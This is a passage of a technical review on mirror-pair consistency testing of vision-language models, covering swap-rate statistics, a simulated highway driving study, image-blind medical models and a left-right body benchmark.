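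The tester also needs a rule for replies that contain no usable answer. Liu and colleagues count such a reply as wrong and its pair as inconsistent. Dropping these pairs instead can discard much of the data. Kimi-K2.6, one of the hosted models in the highway study, gave unusable replies on 28.2% of calls. If these were spread randomly across calls, only about half the pairs would have two usable replies (0.718² ≈ 0.52).

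### What an image-blind policy scores

A swap rate above zero does not prove that the model used the image. Suppose a policy ignores the picture and, on each call, answers LEFT with probability p and RIGHT with probability q. It answers LEFT and then RIGHT with probability pq, and RIGHT and then LEFT with probability qp, so it swaps directions on 2pq of all pairs. It gives a directional answer to the original with probability p + q. Its expected swap rate is therefore

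2pq / (p + q).

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the rate is 0.06/0.4 = 0.15. For a fixed p + q, the rate is highest when p and q are equal, where it is (p + q)/2. The expected rate is therefore at most 0.2 for a policy that steers on only 40% of calls.

A policy that ignores the image and always gives the same answer has a swap rate of 0 if that answer is LEFT or RIGHT, and an undefined swap rate otherwise. A model that uses the image to decide when to swerve can also score 0 if it always swerves the same way, so a score of 0 doesn't show whether a model uses the image.

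Action equivariance has a guessing level as well. If the policy with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 answers SLOW the rest of the time, its answers swap correctly on 0.06 of pairs and are both SLOW on 0.6² = 0.36, so it scores 0.42. Guessing at random scores much worse here than always answering SLOW, though neither uses the image.

De Curtò and colleagues recorded 40 directional answers from Kimi-K3 on 144 frames, with nine swaps, a swap rate of 0.225. They attributed the swaps to noise because the model so often contradicted itself on identical pictures. The formula also supports this explanation. Since p + q was about 0.28, an image-blind policy would have an expected swap rate of at most 0.14, or between five and six swaps out of 40. At that rate, nine or more swaps would still occur about one time in ten.

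### Errors that reflection cannot reveal

The policy that steers into the lorry is an example of a general problem. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied VLMs that answer questions about charts. They altered each chart's data so that the correct answer changed by a known rule, then checked whether the model's answer followed that rule. Their main result describes exactly which errors such a check misses, and it also applies to mirror pairs.

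Suppose the model's reply depends only on the correct answer a, through some error function e, so that it replies e(a). On the reflected scene the correct answer is h(a), and the model replies e(h(a)). The tester, who has only the first reply to go on, expects h(e(a)). The error escapes exactly when

e(h(a)) = h(e(a)).

In mathematical terms, e and h commute, meaning that the order in which they are applied makes no difference. Steering into the lorry corresponds to an e that swaps LEFT and RIGHT. This is the same operation as h, and any operation commutes with itself. Always answering SLOW also commutes with h, because both sides of the equation are SLOW. The mirror test does detect a model that always answers LEFT, because the left-hand side is then LEFT and the right-hand side is RIGHT.

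With five actions, we can count the error patterns that a mirror test misses. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign a reply to each correct answer. To commute with h, a model may give any of the five replies when LEFT is correct, and this fixes its reply when RIGHT is correct. When STRAIGHT, SLOW or STOP is correct, it must give one of those three. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 assignments. One of them gets every answer right, and the other 134 contain errors that no mirror pair can reveal, such as always confusing SLOW with STOP.

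Adding other tests can help, because an error then goes undetected only if it commutes with every test's answer map. But tests that expect an unchanged answer can't detect errors of this kind, since every error e commutes with a map that changes nothing. For example, darkening the picture or adding rain may well expose other faults, but it won't expose a driver who reliably picks the blocked lane.

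Adding a test with a different answer map can catch more errors. Suppose the possible answers are left, right, above and below, and the only errors are ones that shuffle these four words. A left-right flip fails to detect three of them: exchanging left and right, exchanging above and below, and doing both. If the tester also turns the picture by a quarter turn, only the last goes undetected. With just two words, adding another transformation doesn't help. The only possible shuffle exchanges the words, and it commutes with the flip. To detect that exchange, the tester needs at least one steering scene with a known correct answer.

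Khanbayov and Kurban tested the theory on real errors. They collected 97 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had mostly stayed the same when they redrew the chart in other styles. Multiplying the chart's values exposed 57 of the 64 errors it could be applied to, whereas swapping two category labels exposed only 2 of 31. In a separate sample of 150 charts with six categories, swapping two labels flagged 8 cases and moving every label along by one flagged 66. This fits the theory, in which swapping two labels misses 48 of the 720 possible shufflings and moving every label along by one misses 6. But swapping labels exposed 52.5% of the equivalent errors from another model, InternVL2-8B, so how much a check misses depends on which mistakes a model tends to make.

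*Relational Response Fields* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for answers represented as lists of numbers. Suppose two such lists differ only in a way the consistency checks do not detect. Any method that estimates the true list from the checks alone must give the same estimate for both, or the same distribution of estimates if the method is randomized. The method's expected error must therefore be at least half the distance between the lists for at least one of them.

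These results need care when applied to a VLM, because a model's mistakes can depend on details of the picture as well as on the correct answer. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* also leaves open the case of a model that answers the same question differently on each call. The theory is most useful for explaining what a perfect score does not establish.

### Consistent answers that ignore the image

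*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports a stark example of consistency without perception in medical VLMs. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and measured consistency by rewording the questions, without mirroring or otherwise altering the X-rays. They counted a model as consistent on a question if none of the rewordings changed its answer. Then they removed the X-ray and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

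The most consistent model also depended least on the image. On 732 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays, rewording changed the answers of LLaVA-Rad Base only 1.5% of the time. On 98.5% of the questions, its answer was both consistent across rewordings and the same without the X-ray. It was right 82.6% of the time, but the correct answer to 81% of PadChest questions was "yes". Removing the X-ray did shift the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", but almost never enough to change its answer.

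Across five model versions and two datasets, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a correlation of −0.89 between how often rewording changed a model's answers and the share of its answers that were consistent but independent of the image. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because answers that change with rewording can't count as consistent. Rewording changed MedGemma Base's answers on 81.7% of PadChest questions, so at most 18.3% could be consistent. Looking only at consistent answers avoids this problem, and the models still differ widely. On PadChest, 49% of MedGemma Base's consistent answers stayed the same without the X-ray, compared with all of LLaVA-Rad Base's. The size of the correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only ten combinations of model and dataset.

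A mirror test makes it harder for a model to score well without looking at the image, because it can't reliably swap LEFT and RIGHT that way. This protection is only partial, since a model can still ignore the image when the answer stays the same under reflection. A high score on hazard reports, or on pairs where the model brakes for both images, therefore needs a blank-image or text-only control beside it, as does a low rate of change under rewording.

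### Small samples and related frames

Swap rates are often calculated from very few answers. When the highway study tested six models on 288 mirror pairs, n_dir ranged from 1 to 199. If a model makes no swaps in n independent trials, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for its true swap rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

| Directional answers, none of them swapped | Upper limit for the true swap rate |
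|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.02 |

A score of zero is strong evidence of a low true rate if it comes from 200 answers, but almost no evidence if it comes from one. The same calculation applies in reverse to perfect scores, so the positive control's ten swaps out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.69.

The denominator can change between runs. De Curtò and colleagues sent the same frames to Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner twice, half an hour apart, and got nine directional answers the first time and 13 the second.

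Frames from a simulator are also not independent. Frames from one drive, or episode, show much the same traffic, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get its neighbours wrong too. Suppose 20 directional answers come from four episodes of five frames each, and the model swaps on every frame of one episode and on none of the rest. Its swap rate is 5/20, or 0.25. The bootstrap is a common way to find an interval for this rate. It draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, recalculates the rate, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those rates is the interval. Drawing individual frames gives roughly 0.10 to 0.45. Drawing whole episodes gives 0 to 0.75, which better reflects the uncertainty of having only four episodes.

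De Curtò and colleagues resampled whole episodes 5,000 times. Khanbayov and Kurban similarly resampled whole templates, because their 900 chart questions came from 300 templates. They warn that resampling single questions would understate the uncertainty.

Resampling fails when a model never swaps, because every new sample scores zero and the interval has no width. The formula above still gives a limit, but n should reflect how many separate situations the model was tested on. If 50 unswapped answers came from only four episodes, a cautious tester would set n to 4, and the upper limit would be 0.60 instead of 0.07.

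## Simulated driving: hazards recognised, directions not exchanged

The highway study, which de Curtò and colleagues released in August 2026, contains three experiments and 32,874 scored model calls. In one, nine VLMs looked at a picture and named an action. In another, six locally run VLMs described the road in a fixed format and were tested on the 288 mirror pairs against the pass marks given earlier. In the third, which the researchers call exploratory, a VLM directed a conventional motion planner.

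### The test for the six local models

The six local models were open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The researchers ran compressed versions on a single graphics processor. Each model received an enlarged, overhead highway-env frame with the ruler and lane key already described. It also received fixed thresholds, but no other information about the particular frame.

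Each model estimated the scene in a set format, and a fixed safety policy used that estimate to choose one of five words. The positive control supplied its own estimates. If one of the local models fails to exchange LEFT and RIGHT, the error is probably in its description of the road, because the policy is fixed. But if the policy has a default side for when both side lanes are open, a model that correctly reports two open lanes will produce the same swerve on both roads.

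Each model first took an entrance test of 16 mirror pairs. Besides meeting the pass marks already given, it had to return a usable reply on at least 95% of calls and score at least 75% on closeness judgements in both plain and balanced accuracy. The researchers applied the same pass marks to the full set of 288 pairs and added 12 simulated drives, in which each model controlled the car.

All six models returned a usable reply every time, but none passed. The paper reports swaps and crashes as rates, which correspond to the counts below.

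| Source of the estimates | Balanced accuracy | Average distance error | Scene equivariance | Action equivariance | Directional answers swapped | Drives with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control | 1.000 | 0.09 m | 1.000 | 1.000 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.867 | 13.1 m | 0.031 | 0.538 | 9 of 93 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma 4-12B | 0.858 | 16.0 m | 0.399 | 0.497 | 0 of 43 | 8 of 12 |
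| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.641 | 11.0 m | 0.007 | 0.215 | 4 of 199 | 1 of 12 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 0.534 | 6.2 m | 0.010 | 0.556 | 15 of 112 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.502 | 53.7 m | 0.000 | 0.872 | 0 of 1 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.445 | 15.3 m | 0.253 | 0.365 | 16 of 134 | 1 of 12 |

Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 were good at judging whether the car ahead was close. But when the frame was mirrored, Gemma 4 never swapped LEFT and RIGHT, and Qwen3.5 did so on only about one directional answer in ten. Ministral had the highest swap rate, 0.134. This is not evidence that it detected which side was free, because an image-blind policy that steered as often as Ministral did, on 112 of the 288 original frames, would have an expected swap rate of up to 0.19. None of the other models exceeded its image-blind maximum either. MiniCPM scored 0.02, although it could have reached 0.35 by guessing evenly between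 the two sides.

Gemma 4's score of zero is fairly strong evidence. If its 43 directional answers were independent, the upper limit for its true swap rate would be 8%. But they were not independent, because the 288 frames came from only 12 episodes. If the answers were spread over all 12 episodes, a cautious limit would be about 26%.

A model can judge closeness well without measuring distance well. Gemma 4's average error of 16 metres is longer than the whole gap to the slow car in the motorway example. Sorting cars into near and far is easier, and an error of that size need not matter when the car is far away. Ministral had the lowest distance error of the six, but it reported danger in almost every frame, catching 99.5% of the hazardous frames and recognising only 7.4% of the safe ones.

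Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.872 on action equivariance, the only score in the group above the pass mark of 0.75. The score means little, because the model steered on only one of the 288 original frames and did not swap that answer when the frame was mirrored. Its descriptions never changed as the reflection required, its judgement of closeness was no better than chance, and it crashed on every drive. Its average distance error of 54 metres may explain the high score. At the simulator's default scale, a frame shows only about 76 metres of road ahead of the car, so an error that large probably means the model usually placed the next car much too far away. A controller given such distances will not react on the original or the mirrored road, so its two actions will match.

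### Swerves that the positive control did not make

The positive control steered on only ten of the 288 pairs. At least 33 of Gemma 4's 43 directional answers therefore came on frames where the control did not steer, as did at least 83 of Qwen3.5's 93 and at least 189 of MiniCPM's 199. The swap rates mostly measure how the models treated roads that required no swerve under the control's rules.

Such answers can still violate equivariance. A needless swerve to the left should become one to the right when the road is reflected, and mostly it didn't. But the earlier caveat about ties matters here, because the frame bank included light traffic and many of its roads may have had free lanes on both sides.

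There is therefore strong evidence that the side these models chose did not depend on the picture. The evidence is much weaker on whether they would steer into the lorry when only one lane is free. Ten scenes like the motorway example are too few to settle that question.

The view from above makes the task harder because a model has to identify the free lane and then translate "upper" into "left". The lane key states this convention, but a model could identify the free lane and still mistranslate its position. Some related models do much better when no translation is needed. The Qwen and InternVL models in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) correctly answered between 72% and 93% of left-right questions about images.

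The local experiment also lacked the control of sending the same picture to a model twice. Its 3,456 calls on the mirror pairs are exactly one per model per picture. Some failed swaps could therefore come from a model whose answers vary even when the picture is the same.

### Larger models that also failed to swap

Of the nine models that named an action directly, four were small, and the researchers accessed the other five over the internet. The paper gives mirror results for these five, each tested on 144 frames.

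| Hosted model | Directional answers | Swapped | What its actions depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50 | 0 | distance to the car ahead |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 13 | 0 | distance, more coarsely |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0 | undefined | whether the picture showed a road |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 0 | unclear, with many unusable replies |
| Kimi-K3 | 40 | 9 | mostly chance |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B is the most instructive case. The median distance to the car ahead was 5 metres when it answered STOP, 26.8 metres when it answered SLOW and 33.2 metres when it answered LEFT, although nobody had told it to order its actions by distance. It never answered RIGHT on any frame or under any condition. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that, for this model, LEFT meant something closer to "the road is clear, go around" than a choice of side.

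When the 50 frames it had answered LEFT were reflected, the model answered SLOW 25 times, LEFT 24 times and STOP once. Reflection leaves distances unchanged, so a model that responded to distance alone would have answered LEFT all 50 times. Random variation can't account for the 26 changed answers, because the model changed its answer on only 2.1% of identical pictures. The left-right layout evidently affected its answers, though not in the way the answer map requires.

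Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner used all five actions, but it answered STRAIGHT on 39 of the 81 frames with an obstacle less than 18 metres ahead. Its mirror result is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper's text reports no swaps in 13 directional answers, but its breakdown of the replies shows two LEFT answers becoming RIGHT, which would make the rate 2/13 (0.15). The breakdown may itself contain a mistake, because it lists nine reflected replies for eight RIGHT answers. Both rates are low, but 13 answers are too few for a firm conclusion.

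The researchers ran the whole hosted experiment twice, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Cosmos3 had swap rates of zero both times. The failure is therefore not limited to small or compressed models. However, the study tested only open models, not the leading proprietary ones.

The four small models varied their actions too little for a mirror test to reveal much. De Curtò and colleagues examined records of each model controlling a simulated drone and a simulated ground vehicle. In five of these eight combinations of model and vehicle, the model chose the same action at least 98% of the time. Two models produced numerically identical trajectories in ten runs, which looked like a software fault until the researchers found that both always answered STRAIGHT.

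### Changing the prompt

MiniCPM-V-4.5 behaved very differently in the two experiments. When it was hosted and asked to name an action, it answered SLOW on 142 of 144 frames and never steered. In the local experiment, which used a structured format and a labelled picture, it gave 199 directional answers on 288 frames. The compression also differed, so the prompt may not fully explain the difference in behaviour.

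A separate experiment varied only the wording, with 100 queries for each combination of model and prompt. It measured the share of queries in which a model gave its most common action, where 1.00 means it always gave the same action.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MiniCPM-V-4.5 | SmolVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| With worked examples | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| With a warning against repetition | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

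The warning was that earlier controllers had failed by giving the same action on every frame. It made Qwen2.5-VL-72B far more repetitive and MiniCPM far less so. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer also halved MiniCPM's figure, to 0.49.

These results don't show that a better prompt would make a model swap LEFT and RIGHT when the scene is mirrored. The experiment measured how varied a model's actions were, and a model can vary its actions without regard to the road. SmolVLM had the most varied actions of the four small models, but on the drone the layout of the scene accounted for only 8% of that variation. It remains an open question whether step-by-step reasoning helps a model make the swap, though this would be easy to test.

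Highway-env's pictures also limit the result, because they are simple coloured shapes seen from above and look nothing like the view through a windscreen. Some evidence suggests that weak use of the image carries over to real roads. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) put yes-or-no driving questions to six open VLMs, including SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using mostly real road photographs. The models still gave confident driving decisions when a blank picture replaced the photograph. On the questions about bad weather, SmolVLM leaned heavily towards "no". It was right 85.8% of the time when the correct answer was "no" and 43.8% when it was "yes". The study did not test mirrored images, so it does not show whether the same models would exchange LEFT and RIGHT on a real road.

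### Why the crash rates misled

Four of the six local models crashed on only one drive in 12. To find out how much perception is needed to crash so rarely, de Curtò and colleagues ran several simple policies on 32 drives each. One was a scripted controller that read the vehicles' true positions from the simulator, and the others used no information about the road.

| Policy | Average distance | Total reward | Average speed | Drives with a crash |
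|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always SLOW | 514 m | 19.64 | 20.1 m/s | 1 of 32 |
| Scripted controller | 445 m | 16.34 | 23.5 m/s | 12 of 32 |
| Random action | 339 m | 12.05 | 22.7 m/s | 25 of 32 |
| Always LEFT | 211 m | 6.92 | 25.0 m/s | 28 of 32 |
| Always RIGHT | 197 m | 7.01 | 25.0 m/s | 32 of 32 |
| Always STRAIGHT | 146 m | 5.13 | 28.1 m/s | 32 of 32 |

Always answering SLOW beat the scripted controller on distance, reward and crashes. The simulator's rules explain much of this. According to Farama Foundation's *Actions*, the built-in actions are to change lane left or right, go faster, go slower or do nothing. There is no action for stopping, so SLOW and STOP have the same effect. The default target speeds in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* are 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, so a car repeatedly told to slow down settles at 20, or 72 kilometres an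 hour. Other vehicles start at 23 to 25 metres per second by default, according to Farama Foundation's documentation of the vehicle model. Most of the traffic ahead therefore pulls away from the slow car, which rarely has a chance to hit anything.

The policy that always answers LEFT has a similar explanation. Once the car reaches the edge of the road, the simulator ignores further lane changes in that direction, so the car stays in the outer lane until it hits another vehicle.

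The scripted controller earned less total reward than the slow car because crashes cut its drives short. Dividing distance by speed gives roughly 19 seconds per drive for the scripted controller and 26 for the slow car. At those durations, the scripted controller earned more per second, about 0.86 against 0.77. Under the default settings that Farama documents, the speed bonus starts at 20 metres per second, so the slow car earns almost none of it. De Curtò and colleagues acknowledge that the scripted controller was a weak reference because its habit of going straight at high speed caused collisions. The result shows that this simulator rewards caution without perception, but it does not rule out a controller that does better by using perception.

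Qwen3.5 used the same strategy, choosing SLOW for 308 of 310 decisions on its 12 drives, although it had given 93 directional answers on the still frames. Its single crash is therefore almost no evidence of how well it sees. Gemma 4 judged closeness about as well but crashed on eight drives. Ranking the models by crashes would even place Qwen3-VL, whose closeness judgements were worse than chance, above the positive control, which measured distances to within centimetres. The difference between one crash and two is also meaningless with so few drives, since the 95% interval for a crash rate of one in 12 is 0.2% to 38%.

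Comparing a model's decisions with the scripted controller's was no more reliable. A policy of always going STRAIGHT agreed with the controller at least as often as any of the four small models did. For two of the models, shuffling the order of their actions did not lower the agreement, so those actions can't have depended much on what was happening at the time.

*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) found a related problem in a danger score that compares camera images with written captions and can be used to train a simulated robot. The score depended on how the captions related to one another as text. The paper concludes that even if training with the score produces a better policy, this does not show that the score perceives hazards. Its experiment with a policy in the loop covered only one environment and one training algorithm, so it provides limited support.

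### A vote on hazards

If Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 can judge closeness but not direction, a designer can use them for closeness and something else for direction. De Curtò and colleagues tried this by combining the models' judgements in a vote. Each model judges whether there is a hazard in the original frame and in its reflection, which gives four votes, and two are enough to report a hazard. The reflection serves as a second look because the correct judgement is the same for both pictures.

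The researchers chose the two models and the threshold using the 16 frames from the entrance test, then fixed both before looking at the results for the other 272.

| Method | Share of frames decided | Balanced accuracy | Hazards recognised | Safe roads recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original frame only | 100% | 0.869 | 82.1% | 91.7% |
| Vote, with a tie counting as a hazard | 100% | 0.954 | 95.8% | 95.0% |
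| Vote, with no decision on a tie | 82.4% | 0.973 | 94.6% | 100% |
| Vote, unanimous decisions only | 64.7% | 0.996 | 99.2% | 100% |

The vote corrected 35 of Gemma 4's errors and introduced four new ones. The vote's balanced accuracy was 0.954 (95% interval 0.895 to 0.990). Because the vote adds a second model and a second view at the same time, the comparison does not show how much the reflection contributed.

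Counting a tied vote as a hazard seems a better default for a car than leaving it undecided. The percentages correspond to 212 hazardous frames and 60 safe ones. The vote tied on 48 of these, of which 45 were hazardous. Leaving ties undecided raises balanced accuracy, but it removes three false alarms from the score while passing 45 real hazards to whatever system takes over. If that system handles them badly, the higher balanced accuracy would not mean a safer car.

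The researchers devised the vote after the models had failed the main test, and the 272 frames resemble the 16 used for selection. To check whether the choice was a fluke of those 16 frames, they repeated the selection 12 times, each time leaving out all the frames from one episode and testing on those. The same two models and the same threshold were selected every time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.951, which is good evidence that the choice was not a fluke. This check can't show that the vote would work on another simulator or a real camera.

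They then combined the vote with the deterministic program, which still handled collisions and the space on either side. The combination agreed with the positive control's policy on 93.4% of the 272 frames, and its actions matched the answer map exactly. The exact match follows largely from the design. The vote uses both members of a mirror pair, so starting from the reflection gives it the same two pictures and, if the models repeat their answers, the same four votes. The program that steers had already passed the mirror test. Only seven of the reference actions were directional. The comparison also used stored frames, so the combined system has not yet been tested while driving.

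### A planner that follows the model's instructions

The exploratory experiment used a simulated rover with a forward-facing camera to test whether good control software could make up for a VLM's poor directions. Once a second, Gemma 4 chose one of five instructions. A model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short movement and carries out the first part of it, turned the instruction into a target speed and a sideways offset. The controller also received the obstacles' true positions and kept the rover away from them regardless of the instruction.

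The researchers ran the rover in 25 simulated worlds and changed only the source of the instructions.

| Source of instructions | Goals reached | Share of steps with STOP |
|---|---|---|
| None, controller alone | 23 of 25 | 0% |
| Program with true positions | 23 of 25 | 7.2% |
| Random | 14 of 25 | 21.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 8 of 25 | 81.6% |
| Gemma 4, mirrored picture | 8 of 25 | 81.2% |
| Gemma 4, blank picture | 0 of 25 | 100% |

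The mirrored condition flipped the picture but left the simulated world unchanged. A model that steered by the picture would have given instructions for the wrong side and should have done worse. Gemma 4 reached eight goals both with and without mirroring, and never chose RIGHT. But it chose STOP on more than four in five steps, so it had few chances to steer well or badly. It did react to whether a scene was present, since it stopped on every step when the picture was blank.

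Reaching the goal was a poor measure of perception here as well. A source that always answered LEFT reached 24 of 25 goals, one more than the controller reached alone. No source caused a collision, because the controller was given the obstacle positions.

A harder version, run in 32 worlds, removed those positions. A controller that still had them reached 30 goals and collided twice. Without them and without a VLM, it reached one goal and collided 31 times. When Gemma 4 supplied only the sideways instruction, the rover collided in all 32 worlds. With mirrored pictures, it reached five goals and collided 27 times. If both conditions used the same worlds, a difference this lopsided would arise by chance about one time in 16, so it is weak evidence that the model perceives the side and then picks the wrong one.

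The records for this experiment are also incomplete. The researchers no longer had the exact model version identifier or the separate program that ran the harder test, so they call the experiment exploratory. In its last condition, Gemma 4 controlled speed as well as direction. Collisions fell to 11 of 32, but the rover reached no goals because the model answered STOP on 87% of steps.

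## Mirrored photographs and scans: questions about left and right

In highway-env, a model had to find the free lane and then work out whether it was on the driver's left or right. A question about a photograph, such as which side of the plate the cup is on, doesn't require the second step. If VLMs reliably swap "left" and "right" in their answers when the photograph is mirrored, their difficulty in highway-env comes from something the driving task adds. The evidence is mixed, and the results depend a good deal on whose left the question means.

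### An untrained model's paired answers

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training it further. They paired spatial questions about images and videos with transformed versions. A transformation could flip the picture, turn it upside down, change its colours, or alter the text, for instance by reordering the options or negating the question.

The untrained model was jointly correct on 24.1% of pairs and consistent on 61.4%, so its answers did not match on the other 38.6%. A mismatched pair contains at most one correct answer, so at most 24.1 + 38.6/2, or 43.4%, of all answers were correct and at least 56.6% were wrong. From the consistency score alone, we could conclude only that at least 19.3% were wrong. If every mismatched pair had exactly one correct answer, and that answer was for the original image in half of those pairs, then F, the failure rate after a correct first answer,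 would be 19.3/(24.1 + 19.3), or about 0.44.

These scores combine reflection with other transformations. A model that repeats its answer passes the pairs made by changing colours and fails the left-right questions made by flipping. A pooled consistency of 61.4% is therefore compatible with either a good or a bad score on flips. The untrained model did slightly worse on a second group of transformations that Liu and colleagues had set aside for testing, with 56.6% of pairs consistent and 22.3% jointly correct. Flips may not have been the hardest part, since the model mastered the geometric transformations quickly once training began, while the changes to the text stayed difficult for longer.

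### Photographs and their flips

Salazar and colleagues looked separately at questions about where one object is relative to another, such as whether the dog is to the left of the cat, and questions about where a single object is in the picture. The photographs came from existing collections and ranged from posed scenes with two objects to everyday street and household scenes.

Qwen3-VL-4B answered 85.3% of 1,846 questions about relations correctly when the prompt listed the permitted answers, and 85.1% when it didn't. It did worse on 3,407 questions about the position of a single object, with 72.1% correct with the list and 55.7% without it, the large difference described earlier. These figures cover "above" and "below" as well as "left" and "right".

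The similar accuracy on original and flipped photographs suggests that flipping doesn't make the images much harder for the model, but it is weak evidence that the model passes a mirror test. Suppose that half the originals call for "left" and half for "right". A model that always answers "left" gets 50% on both the originals and the flips, but it fails every pair because its answer doesn't change when the image is flipped.

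More generally, if a model gets a share A of the originals right and a share B of the flips, its joint correctness J must satisfy

A + B − 1 ≤ J ≤ min(A, B).

J is at its lower limit when as few pairs as possible have errors on both sides, and at its upper limit when the errors on the two sides fall on the same pairs. With 85% accuracy on both sides, J could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, which would be respectable even at the lower limit. With 55.7% on both sides, J could be as low as 11.4%, so similar accuracies on the two sides would not settle the question.

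Salazar and colleagues went on to study only the pairs that the model answered correctly both times, so those pairs can't narrow the range. Their main experiment on photographs covered 959 cases for relations and 1,770 for single objects. A small open model can therefore correctly swap "left" and "right" when many ordinary photographs are mirrored. But the selection probably favours clear pictures with easily recognised objects. It can also include lucky guesses, since a model guessing evenly between "left" and "right" would answer both pictures correctly in a quarter of pairs.

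The same researchers also drew simple pictures of coloured shapes. In one set, a single shape sat at the top, bottom, left or right. In another, a second shape sat in the centre for comparison. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered all 400 questions in each set. Mirroring a picture with a shape on the left gives one with a shape on the right, and the sets already contain both kinds, so a perfect score comes close to passing a mirror test.

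Highway-env's frames are also made of simple coloured shapes, but Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger model from the same family, swapped only 16 of its 134 directional answers on them. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and the highway study used a compressed version. Still, it suggests that crude graphics alone do not explain the highway failures. The road frames also contain more objects, and "left" in them means the driver's left, not the left side of the picture.

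### Whose left?

Suppose a woman faces the camera and raises her left hand, which appears on the right of the photograph. The question "Which side is the raised hand on?" then has two answers. The viewer-centred answer, which uses the picture's left and right, is "right", and the body-centred answer, which uses the woman's, is "left". If she turned her back to the camera, both answers would be "left".

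Image left and body left also agree for a driver looking at the road through a forward-facing camera. They differ in highway-env, where the car drives towards the right of the screen and its left is at the top. An instruction such as LEFT is body-centred there and means the car's left.

Flipping the photograph of the woman changes both answers:

| Question | Original photograph | Flipped photograph |
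|---|---|---|
| On which side of the picture is the raised hand? | right | left |
| Which hand is she raising? | left | right |

The answer map is the same for both questions. Suppose a model always gives the viewer-centred answer, even when the question asks which hand she is raising. It answers "right" and then "left" when the correct answers are "left" and then "right", so it is wrong both times but still passes the mirror test. This is the blind spot described earlier, and an answer key is needed to find the mistake.

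*MirrorQA* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,549 multiple-choice questions about the bodies of people and animals in photographs, such as which eye a woman has open or which paw a wolf is lifting. The correct answer always uses the subject's own left and right. The test shows a model each photograph once and never shows its reflection, so despite the name it is not a paired flip test.

The annotators avoided questions that a model could answer from general knowledge. For example, they did not ask which wrist a watch is on, because most people wear one on the left. They also balanced the left and right answers. Of the questions, 4,153 have two options, and 1,396 questions about animals' legs have four (left front, right front, left rear and right rear).

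| Who answered | Preparation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three students, by majority vote | none | 99.28% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | trained on MirrorQA questions | 65.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | three worked examples | 61.00% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | none | 58.05% |
| ChatGPT-5 | three worked examples | 52.00% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | none | 46.70% |
| Random choice | none | 42.46% |

The students and the two closed models answered 500 questions each, while the open models answered the full test set of 1,107. The best score, 65.40%, came from a small open model trained on other questions from the same benchmark. Without such training, the ten smaller open models scored between about 42% and 48%, hardly better than chance.

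The averages overstate how well the closed models told people's left from right. On people's body parts, where guessing gives 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro without examples correctly answered 48.4% of the "left" questions and 64.1% of the "right" questions, an average of about 56%. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 52%. Gemini did better on animals' eyes and ears, but there were few of those questions.

Liu, Peng and colleagues sorted the mistakes of the two best models by hand. Confusing the viewer's left with the subject's accounted for 55.1% of Gemini's errors and 51.3% of the trained LLaVA's. About a third came from picking out the wrong body part, and most of the rest from something blocking the view. A mirror test might well miss the left-right confusion behind more than half of the errors if the model repeated it on the reflection.

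### Signs of failure without mirror pairs

MirrorQA has no mirror pairs, but its scores still give some information about how a model would do on them. If a photograph shows a horse lifting its left front leg, its reflection shows a horse lifting its right front leg. An equivariant model is either right about both images or wrong about both. So if left-leg and right-leg photographs are otherwise alike, an equivariant model must have the same accuracy on each kind.

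The trained LLaVA was far from this, getting 94.4% of the "left front" questions right but only 22.9% of the "right front" questions. If it did as badly on reflected photographs as on ordinary ones, it could get both questions right in at most 23% of those mirror pairs. Janus-Pro-7B, another open model trained on the benchmark, got 86.8% on people's left and 7.2% on their right. Gaps this wide are hard to explain by the asymmetry of real photographs, which arises because more people are right-handed. Such unequal accuracies are good evidence that the models weren't equivariant, though equal ones would not have shown that they were, for the reason given above.

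Some of this is a bias toward certain positions in the list of options. To measure it, Liu, Peng and colleagues repeated each question with the options in every rotated order and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61% to 44%, and ChatGPT-5 from 52% to 34%. Guessing would score about 19% on the benchmark's mix of questions, so both models were using some information from the pictures. This is also a paired test, but it changes the text instead of the image, and the answer map applies to the option letters.

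Accuracy improved substantially with model size in one family but only slightly in another. Untrained Qwen2.5-VL rose from 45.3% at 7 billion parameters to 58.1% at 72 billion, while InternVL3 rose from 43.6% at 8 billion to 46.8% at 78 billion. Neither is close to human accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen is the model that swapped none of its 50 directional answers on the highway.

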